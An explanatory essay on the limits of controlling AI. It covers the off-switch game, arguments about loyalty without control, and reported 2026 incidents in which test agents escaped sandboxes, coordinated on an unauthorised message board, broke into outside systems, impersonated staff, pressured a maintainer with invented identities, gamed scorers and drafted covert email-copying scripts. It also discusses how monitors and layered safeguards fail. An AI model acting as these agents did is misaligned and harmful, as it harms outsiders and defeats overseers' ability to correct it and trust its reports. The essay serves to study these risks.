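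The law's condition also fails for some of the most useful responses. A boat tied firmly to a post stays in about the same place whichever way the wind blows, so one response deals with all the disturbances. Similarly, pressing a working off switch gives the same result however the machine misbehaves. This helps only if people press the switch before the damage is done and the machine has not prevented them from pressing it.

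### The off-switch game

A capable agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In a model called the off-switch game, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley studied a different kind of agent, one that wants whatever a particular person wants but is unsure what that is.

Suppose such an agent is considering an action, such as booking its user an expensive holiday. It thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to the user and a probability of 0.4 that it is worth −20. The user knows which. The agent has three options:

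| Option | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and let the user switch it off | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

If the agent defers to the user, the user allows a good action and stops a bad one. The agent therefore does best, by its own standards, to leave the off switch working. This is true whether or not anyone can predict the agent's plans. Its reason to stay correctable comes from its uncertainty and the user's knowledge.

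People make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, which is still much better than the alternatives. Deferring stays better than switching off until the user is wrong about 43% of the time.

The argument gets weaker as the agent becomes more confident. Suppose it has watched the user for a year and is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting without asking is worth 9.7, while deferring to a user who is wrong 10% of the time is worth only about 8.9. The agent therefore expects to serve the user better by ignoring the off switch. This may do little harm if it has learned the user's wishes correctly, but the user most needs the switch when the agent is 99% sure and wrong.

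The game also assumes that the agent has the same goal as the user. Developers do not know how to reliably give a language model that goal, and the user's knowledge of what is good for them would not help an agent that had a different one.

The user doesn't have to predict the agent's plan, but they do have to judge it when they see it. This is easy if the plan is for a holiday. It would be much harder if the plan relied on science the user had never heard of, as a plan for an air conditioner would have in the 10th century. A user who was only guessing would be wrong about half the time, and at that error rate the agent would do better to switch itself off than to ask.

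### The potted fern

Aguirre uses a thought experiment to ask whether a loyal AGI would be under its creator's control. In it, you are a new AGI committed to carrying out the will of your creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left you detailed notes, and you can ask it one question a week, but you would have to make many decisions without it. Aguirre thinks the gap in speed and ability makes meaningful control impossible, even if your intentions are good.

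Aguirre's thought experiment separates loyalty from control. It assumes that the AGI will not turn against people, which is the risk that much writing about AI safety addresses. If the AGI thought 100 times as fast as its creator, a week between questions would feel to it like nearly two years. By the time it received an answer, it might have dealt with thousands of matters that the question did not cover. The creator could be well cared for without being in control, like a cat with a devoted owner.

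The fern is a poor stand-in for people in one respect, because it cannot set goals, and control as Chin and colleagues define it begins with setting them. A fern would have no control over even a slow, unintelligent servant. People can say what they want, notice when they haven't got it, and change their minds.

Aguirre's other comparison is closer. He imagines the chief executive of a large company in which everyone else works 100 times as fast. Chief executives already know very little of what their staff do, and they manage by understanding the big picture and making the large decisions. But in this executive's eight-hour day, each employee would do 800 hours of work, or about 20 ordinary working weeks. The executive would have to run the company with only a few meetings for each year of work the staff did.

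Shareholders control companies on roughly that schedule, but they can sell their shares or replace the board, and accountants who work at the same speed as the managers check the books. The executive could also order the staff to stop and wait before doing anything irreversible. Loyal staff would obey, and a loyal AGI might propose this itself. But waiting takes time, and Aguirre expects competition to push executives and military commanders into handing over more and more decisions, until all they do is click "yes, go ahead". This seems a more realistic way to lose control than a rebellion, and it could happen even if the AGI's advice were predictably good.

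AI developers hope to close the gap by having each generation of AI help to align the next, and Aguirre extends his fern analogy to this plan. The fern charms a first-grader with its fronds, the first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Aguirre thinks the company would do what the fern wanted only to the extent that its bosses happened to care about ferns. Small losses add up along such a chain. If each of 20 handovers had a 95% chance of preserving the fern's wishes, the chance that they all did would be about 36%. Unlike the fern, though, developers are present at every step and can test and correct each new model, although they would be less and less able to judge the results.

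Aguirre says it "approaches a mathematical fact" that nobody could control a superintelligence. He chose "approaches" partly because the formal results are less thorough and less well vetted than those in pure mathematics, and partly because he hopes that some very carefully constructed general intelligence could have provable safety properties. He also sees a case that people could manage an AGI at around the human level, since the many clever and independent people already in the world are more or less manageable.

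### Letting AGI write the rules

People could also limit which systems a fast and unpredictable AGI runs directly. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, proposes that AGI should write programs and procedures for running important systems but not run those systems itself. He points out that hospitals and air traffic controllers use checklists because people are creative but unreliable. Language models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, which makes them creative and unreliable too, so he finds it odd to want to put them in charge of the same systems.

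Under his proposal, an AGI might design a new method for balancing a power grid. It would write the method as an ordinary program that always gives the same output for the same input, divide the program into modules, and explain each one. Engineers would test the program and, where possible, prove that the most critical parts were correct. People would then decide whether to use it, through elected bodies or even a referendum for large social questions.

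This deals with part of the fern's problem. The grid program might make a decision in a thousandth of a second, but people could spend a year studying the program before using it. They would need to understand the program rather than the mind that wrote it, just as passengers rely on tests of an aeroplane rather than on knowing how its designer thinks.

Even simple fixed programs can do things that nobody can foresee without running them. Rivelli answers this objection by saying he would prefer programs that engineers have verified to be free of such behaviour, and would keep monitoring the others. He accepts that no arrangement gives an absolute guarantee against an AGI that sets out to deceive, but thinks the risk would be smaller if the AGI had a narrow technical job and the final programs had no aims of their own. But a program can still contain a hidden flaw that its author put there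 on purpose, so this reply depends on how good the checks are.

A harder problem for the proposal is that people can only check programs they can follow, while Rivelli hopes that AGI will write programs far larger and more complex than human programmers can manage. He suggests that experts could ask the AGI to explain the difficult parts, but that means trusting it again. Fixed behaviour doesn't solve this, because a program with a hundred million lines can be perfectly consistent and still baffle everyone who reads it, so the proposal works best for tasks that need only a short program.

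It would also leave a lot of work undone. Nobody can write a fixed program in advance for comforting a patient or investigating a new disease, and Rivelli takes seriously the worry that such programs are too inflexible for problems like climate change. His scheme suits power grids and railway signals, where a mistake could be disastrous.

### Control for a thousand years

Ellen and his mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry, believe that keeping AGI safe in the long term is impossible in principle, even if it starts out friendly. Their reasons have little to do with prediction or with the undecidability of programs. The argument goes roughly as follows:

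1. AGI would be machinery that learns, and that makes and replaces its own parts without any help from people.
2. The parts and the code would vary. Those whose effects on their surroundings helped them to last or to spread would become more common, as in natural selection.
3. Machines and the factories that make them thrive in conditions that would kill people, including extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
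4. Any control system can detect and correct only a small fraction of the machinery's effects on the world, whereas selection acts on all of them.
5. So the machinery would gradually change the Earth to suit itself, whatever its original goals were, until people could no longer survive.

Ellen counts AGI as safe if conditions on Earth stay within the range that people need to survive. He uses "long term" to mean forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice.

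Critics accept that the pressure in the second step is real but doubt that an intelligent system must always give in to it. Whether a system can resist seems to depend on the system and its surroundings, and it is easy to describe a simple imaginary world in which one does. That would make the argument a plausible scenario rather than a proof of impossibility. They also point out that intelligent beings sometimes resist such pressures for a very long time. Most Hindus in India, for example, do not eat beef, though cattle would be a convenient source of food.

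Ellen replies that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a very short time in evolutionary terms. This fits poorly with his own practical standard of a thousand years. His better reply is that cattle need much the same air, water and temperatures as people, while machines do not. Still, the fact that machines would benefit from a hotter or more toxic planet does not show that nothing could stop them from creating one.

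The fourth step is the weakest. A control system has to keep a limited number of conditions, such as the temperature and the oxygen in the air, within the range that people can tolerate. It can do this without tracing every effect of the machinery, just as a thermostat can correct a room's temperature without information about why it changed. Ellen thinks there are too many such conditions to measure and correct, and some dangers might go unnoticed for decades, as the effects of lead in petrol did. But that claim depends on how many conditions there are and how quickly anyone could detect problems, so it needs evidence from biology and engineering.

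People also have no thousand-year guarantee for anything else they depend on. No engineer would promise that a dam will hold that long, and the people below it rely on later generations to inspect and repair it. Ellen's argument could still be a good reason for caution, because an AGI that no longer needed people might not let them repair it. But the argument applies only to machinery that can sustain itself. An AI that did all the world's office work but relied on human workers to make its chips and run its power stations would not meet the first condition. People who find the argument convincing therefore have a reason to keep chip factories and power stations dependent on human workers, and they can do so without knowing what the machines would otherwise evolve into.

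## How far control of AI systems has held in practice

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked real computers or people outside the test. All three could stop their tests once they noticed, but AISI took up to three days to notice, OpenAI took eight days, and Anthropic took about three months.

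Control includes directing a system as well as stopping it, and the testers had failed to direct these agents. They had also switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the incidents are better evidence of how the models behave without those safeguards than of how they behave in the products people use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw. The company meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but both barriers failed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. By 19 July, they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

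Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiments exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those 1,200 agents joined the attack.

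The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the secret code that counted as a right answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. On both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test. Some joined in even though they noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, with one writing that it was "arguably unauthorized."

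The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing systems they were supposed to leave alone, and they did this more often as the run went on.

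OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack, and it already had the information to do so without forecasting the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and repaired some flaws, then restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

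The tests ran without three safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products: filters that block dangerous hacking, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. When OpenAI later repeated some of the tests with its usual product software and instructions, the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its safeguards against an attack it had already seen. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If one agent in 50 attacked outside systems without the safeguards, one in 5,000 would still do so with them, or several in an experiment with tens of thousands of agents.

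### Tests with an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

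The three models involved behaved differently when they encountered signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in its written reasoning and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that the attack might be real but concluded that its surroundings were fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but warns against concluding much from three cases that were not part of an experiment.

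These models had been through safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products. The company says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks, but the six runs didn't test that claim.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

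In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on alert people.

Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's search. The difference is weak evidence about the models because the tests were so different. AISI had disabled the developers' filters and set a very hard task, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible. OpenAI points out that the agents also had no explicit rules about using the internet. The runs were not independent, since one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. Customers cannot use either figure to estimate how often a released model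 would attack somebody.

### GPT-6 Astra

AISI went on to test OpenAI's models in a simulation, where no attack could reach a real system. It was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed one against a target outside the scope of its task:

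| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra still occasionally did this after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

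AISI had again switched off the filters designed to block such attacks, so 29.2% is not an estimate for the public version of Astra. The model may also have detected that it was in a simulation. That could bias the result in either direction, because a model might show less restraint when its actions have no real consequences or behave better when it is being watched.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's statement that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also judged Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office work. Both sets of results may be right, because a model can learn to respect limits in the situations its developer tests and still ignore them in others. A single score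 for obedience may therefore not mean much.

In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building the network without deliberately leaving a way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

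The model was told to break in this time, so it was not disobeying. The result matters because developers also rely on network defences to contain their own agents, and AISI's specialists had overestimated how long their defences would last. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack, including that no human or AI defenders responded and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

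### Ordinary use

Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, mostly for tasks such as drafting letters and fixing code, and the systems usually do roughly what people ask. AISI said it had no clear indication that systems outside testing were behaving as its agents had. Ordinary use is therefore evidence of control, and it covers far more cases than any experiment.

It would be stronger evidence if people reliably noticed failures. The first two breached organisations that Anthropic contacted had not detected the breaches, and Anthropic found them only because it searched for them. If agents in ordinary use attacked outsiders at a thousandth of the rate Anthropic found in its search, a billion tasks would lead to about 40 attacks.

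Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic knows more about the model than anyone else, but it profits from selling it. The disagreement over Astra is a good reason to want outside tests as well.

### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

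People already need AI to supervise AI. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. With AGI, the supervisor might also be less capable than the system it was checking.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a small version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their method had three steps:

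1. They trained a weak model on a task, using the right answers.
2. The weak model labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a stronger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the stronger model on the right answers, to find out the best score it could be expected to reach.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, which is (result − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score). Suppose the weak model scores 60, the strong model it trained scores 72, and the ceiling is 84. The performance gap recovered is 12/24, or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that the strong model scored the same as its supervisor, and 1 would mean that the supervisor's mistakes had not lowered the strong model's score.

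Researchers trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. A strong model can outperform its supervisor because it learned a lot from its earlier training, and it uses the labels mainly to identify the task. But if the supervisor makes the same mistake consistently, the strong model may learn it too.

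The result is evidence that a weaker supervisor can be of some use, but it is far from a method for controlling AGI. Researchers need the right answers to calculate the ceiling, and they won't have them for problems that no person can solve. The strong model in the experiment was also not deceptive.

More recent work has gone beyond labelling examples. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do safety research, had mitigated all ten alignment failures it gave them. This suggests that AI can help repair faults quickly. But those failures had already been identified, whereas in the message board case, OpenAI did not identify the failure in time.

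Checking whether an AI monitor works is also difficult. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, a case study AISI published in November 2026, found that the choice of attack policy in these tests can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

### Which parts people had foreseen

People had usually foreseen the general kind of failure but not the details.

| Incident | What people had foreseen | What they had not foreseen |
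|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents cheat on tests | Agents with separate tasks would cooperate by the hundred |
| Anthropic's breaches | Agents in hacking tests should have no internet access | Their access was open, and one invented target shared its name with a real company |
| AISI's live test | Open internet access carried some risk | An agent would use it to deceive real people |

AI models were already known to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time. AISI announced this on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The theory of instrumental convergence had also predicted some of the agents' behaviour. Several stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the whole group.

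AISI could look for supply-chain attacks in its simulation because it knew about earlier incidents. But it said a full assessment also requires finding failures that no previous model has shown, which it called "an urgent and open technical question".

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The agent never ran them. OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages. If so, a safety measure caused a failure that a list of earlier failures would not have included.

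### Early proof or correctable mistakes

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the off-switch game, calls the 2026 incidents "significant loss of control events". He points out that agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and thinks something similar could easily happen in financial markets. Other evidence supports his view. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found in early July, but within about a day of the tests restarting, agents had rebuilt their message board and got back onto the internet by other means. In AISI's simulation, each newer model completed more unrequested attacks than the one before.

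These incidents can also be read as engineering failures of a familiar type. A manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the testers' technology enforced a different boundary from the one in their instructions. Security companies make money from fixing such problems, but the description fits Anthropic's case well. Anthropic itself calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The description fits OpenAI's case less well, because its agents broke through barriers and OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour.

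Investigators have found ordinary mistakes behind each of the summer's incidents, such as impossible tasks, missing monitoring and ignored alerts, so the engineering reading seems more convincing for these systems. Whether it would also hold for much more capable systems depends partly on whether safeguards fail independently. If a company has three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand will get past all three. But an agent that looks for a weakness they share might get past all three almost as often as it gets past one. OpenAI now recommends overlapping and independent controls for this reason, though it is hard to be sure that controls are independent until something has attacked them.

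The two readings imply different results in future tests. If the failures are correctable, newer models should misbehave less often under the same safeguards, and repairs should also prevent attacks the developers have not seen. If the pessimists are right, newer models will keep finding new ways around the safeguards, or will hide their actions from their monitors. Outsiders would have to design the tests, and normal safeguards would need to be switched on. METR has asked for investigations that could also help, according to The Decoder. It wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause.

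An experiment in October 2026 gave some support to each side. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation whose benchmark supposedly contained the problems. AndreyEx's Russian-language account, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, says some of them impersonated Epoch AI's staff. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

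The cause was the same combination OpenAI had identified in August, an impossible task and extreme persistence, but this time the researchers had created it deliberately. Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to contact its staff. The agents sent 487 messages in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, some agents still returned to the real one.

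## Preparing for systems that cannot be foreseen in detail

The people who tested AI agents in 2026 expected some cheating, but not a message board with 1,200 agents on it. More capable systems will probably bring bigger surprises. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed about what to conclude if nobody can foresee where AI will lead.

### Cowen and Alexander

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argues that nearly everyone alive has lived through an unusual period without radical technological change, and that AI is about to end it. He compares AI to the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw its effects, which included the scientific revolution and the spread of Mao's Red Book. Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either, so the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", which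 treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely.

He also thinks that people who argue about AI risk for long enough talk themselves into "an illusion of predictability". They get more pessimistic the longer they talk, because a disaster is easier to describe than a world that works. This is a good warning about detailed scenarios. A story with nine steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 39% chance of coming true.

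Cowen supports work on alignment, as he would support work to improve any other technology, and has funded some of it. But he objects to halting or slowing AI, and says "we should take the plunge". He argues that refusing AI would not keep people safe in the way that refusing to board a plane would if they had no idea whether it could land, because the old stability is ending with or without AI. He thinks people should at least get something in return for the upheaval, and that AI offers immense benefits, including help with other threats to humanity. He also wanted America to stay ahead of China and saw no prospect of international cooperation.

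Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander tried three ways to make Cowen's argument work. One was to suppose Cowen means that very few things threaten to kill everyone, so AI probably won't. But that depends on whether AI is counted as another major invention or as a more intelligent species, and it isn't obvious which it should be. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human-like one, and he says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time.

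Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. The aliens might want to buy uranium, make converts or colonise Venus. But listing a hundred possibilities doesn't give each a 1% chance. If it did, people could make themselves safer just by thinking of more harmless ones. A third reading is that people are entitled to ignore a danger until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, before anyone had studied it.

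Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure needs an argument. This rule has much the same fault as the list of a hundred possibilities. It gives 50% to "the aliens will kill us", 50% to "they will trade with us" and 50% to "they will ignore us", which can't all be right. But he is right that calling extinction a "distant possibility" is also an estimate, and that Cowen should give a reason for it.

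Alexander's three readings all leave out Cowen's claim that people cannot keep the world as it is. That claim is not a fallacy, but it supports going ahead with AGI only if a slower path would be about as uncertain as a fast one. Ten years without AGI would probably look much more like the past than ten years with it.

### Three cases

People can work out whether to prepare without settling how AI will turn out. Suppose there are three possibilities:

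- **A:** things go well whether or not people prepare.
- **B:** things go well only if people prepare.
- **C:** things go badly whatever preparations people make.

Suppose also that preparing uses up 1 unit of value in every case and gains 100 units in case B, by turning a bad outcome into a good one. In cases A and C it does not change the outcome. If *p* is the probability of B, the expected gain from preparing is 100*p* − 1, so preparation is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than 1%. The calculation does not require the separate probabilities of A and C.

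| Outlook | A | B | C | Expected gain from preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% | 9% | 1% | 8 |
| Pessimist | 5% | 5% | 90% | 4 |
| Fatalist | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% | −0.5 |

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about almost everything, but both should prepare. Only the fatalist should not, because the fatalist thinks B is so unlikely, not because C is so likely. The substantive claim that nobody could prepare for AGI therefore depends on B being nearly impossible. That is a very confident prediction about a future that is supposed to be unpredictable, and a radical agnostic in Cowen's sense has no grounds for making it.

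B also covers every way preparation might help, so it can be quite likely even if each detailed scenario is not. Cowen's warning about the illusion of predictability therefore doesn't count against preparing.

Different numbers can change the answer. If preparing means delaying a technology that would cure diseases, it might do 20 units of harm, and it would be worthwhile only if B were more than 20% likely. Preparation can also backfire. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it makes things go badly in case A, perhaps because a hasty law gives one company a monopoly. The optimist, who thinks A is 90% likely, then expects to lose 9 units this way, which is more than the expected gain of 8, so the optimist would do better not to prepare.

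If C is likely, people could also choose not to build the system. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100, a bad one 0 and a world without AGI 60. Building AGI with preparation is then better than not building it only if the probability of C is below 39%. The 60 is invented, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over what this number should be. Cowen in effect puts it very low, because he thinks the world without AGI is becoming unstable anyway. Someone who likes the world as it is and expects the bad outcome to be extinction might put it at 95.

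### Black swans

People can sometimes prepare for events they can neither predict nor control. The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the idea of a black swan, an event that by definition people do not see coming, in *The Black Swan* (2007). His main advice is to give up trying to predict such events and become robust to them. For example, a bank with large reserves can survive a crash without knowing what will cause it.

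This goes further than the earthquake example, where engineers know what kind of danger to expect. A bank's reserves can cover kinds of losses that have never happened before, because money is useful in many different emergencies. Similarly, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and has nurses who can work from paper is better prepared for a cyberattack by an AI, a burst pipe or a bankrupt software supplier.

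Taleb also explains why people do too little of this. He imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The law prevents the attacks, so nobody learns that it was needed, and the airlines resent the expense.

Robustness helps only if someone survives to recover. Taleb accepts this, and in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, he and his co-authors argued that when an action risks irreversible, worldwide ruin, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to go ahead. Whether his advice on robustness or on precaution applies to AGI depends on whether its worst failures would be recoverable.

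### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work even when the technology improves quickly. They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with unexpected developments. Their suggestions include early-warning systems, reporting rules for AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders, such as software developers, to use AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because everyone would then depend on those companies never making a serious mistake.

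In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by a lot of web software, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security hole, but had not released a new version. A habit of releasing repairs promptly would have closed the hole, and this kind of resilience does not require a forecast of AI.

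In May 2026 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that AI is a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, which also process information for large numbers of people and changed the world in ways nobody predicted. They recommend studying AI's effects as they happen. They also point out that adopting AI can make institutions less resilient, because a statistical model performs well on average partly by doing worse on rare cases. A benefits officer who meets a claimant unlike any other may realise that the rules don't fit, whereas an algorithm may apply its usual categories without flagging the case as unusual. A government that uses AI to summarise letters from the public might likewise miss the one letter that describes a new problem.

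Farrell and Shalizi give an example of preparing for too specific a future. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing large numbers of expert staff would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. A government that acted on this forecast would have lost people who are useful in almost any emergency.

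The main objection to relying on resilience is that resilience works best when harm arrives slowly or in one place at a time. Farrell and Shalizi also think it is a mistake to see large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motives, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their task through several barriers, and a defender has to deal with that either way.

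### Work that has to start early

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, assumes much faster change. If a century of technological progress took a decade, technology would advance by the equivalent of fifty years during a five-year treaty negotiation. Institutions would speed up much less than technology, because people would still need time to read, argue and vote.

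MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave some hard problems to a superintelligence that was on their side, but they argue that others need work before then. A superintelligence can't help with a catastrophe that happens before it exists, and it may arrive too late to prevent a small group from seizing power. Some agreements are also easier to reach early. Countries may agree now on how to share the resources of space, since none of them knows which will be able to use them, but a country that is already far ahead has little reason to share.

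This approach needs more foresight than resilience does, because somebody has to choose which institutions to build. People who draft rules about asteroid mining or the rights of digital minds may be solving problems that never come up, or that take a form the rules don't fit. The work takes little effort compared with what is at stake, so it would pass the 1% test fairly easily if the only risk were that it proved useless. It is harder to justify if the early rules could do harm.

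### Waiting for the problem to take shape

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% in a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, but he opposed most proposals to regulate it. His main reason is that "regulation invites path dependency". A law creates agencies and interest groups that resist changing it, so an early mistake may be permanent.

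Ball gives examples of what a legislator would need to know before legislating. AI systems might learn on the job by keeping more text in view or by updating their own weights, and he thinks the two methods would need completely different rules. Freely available models might prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, or they might be a terrible idea. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he recalls that when the iPhone came out in 2007, anyone could predict that people would carry a web browser in their pockets, but hardly anyone could have predicted Uber. A city that had rewritten its taxi laws for smartphones that year would probably have got them wrong.

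Ball makes exceptions for steps that would help in almost any future. These include rules that require companies to disclose how they manage risks, protection for whistleblowers, and defences against biological and cyber attacks. He doesn't expect any single defence to be perfect. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences for dangerous viruses, but if they check only orders longer than 50 units, a criminal can order pieces of 49 and join them, so governments also need systems that detect outbreaks early.

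This list overlaps heavily with Kapoor and Narayanan's, although Ball expects something like superintelligence soon and they do not. The overlap makes the list more credible, since the case for it doesn't depend on who is right about the pace of AI.

Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, in 2024. A year later he supported its successor, SB 53, partly because newer models had impressed him. Waiting for evidence is supposed to lead to this kind of change, but it works only if the evidence arrives while there is still time to act and governments act on it.

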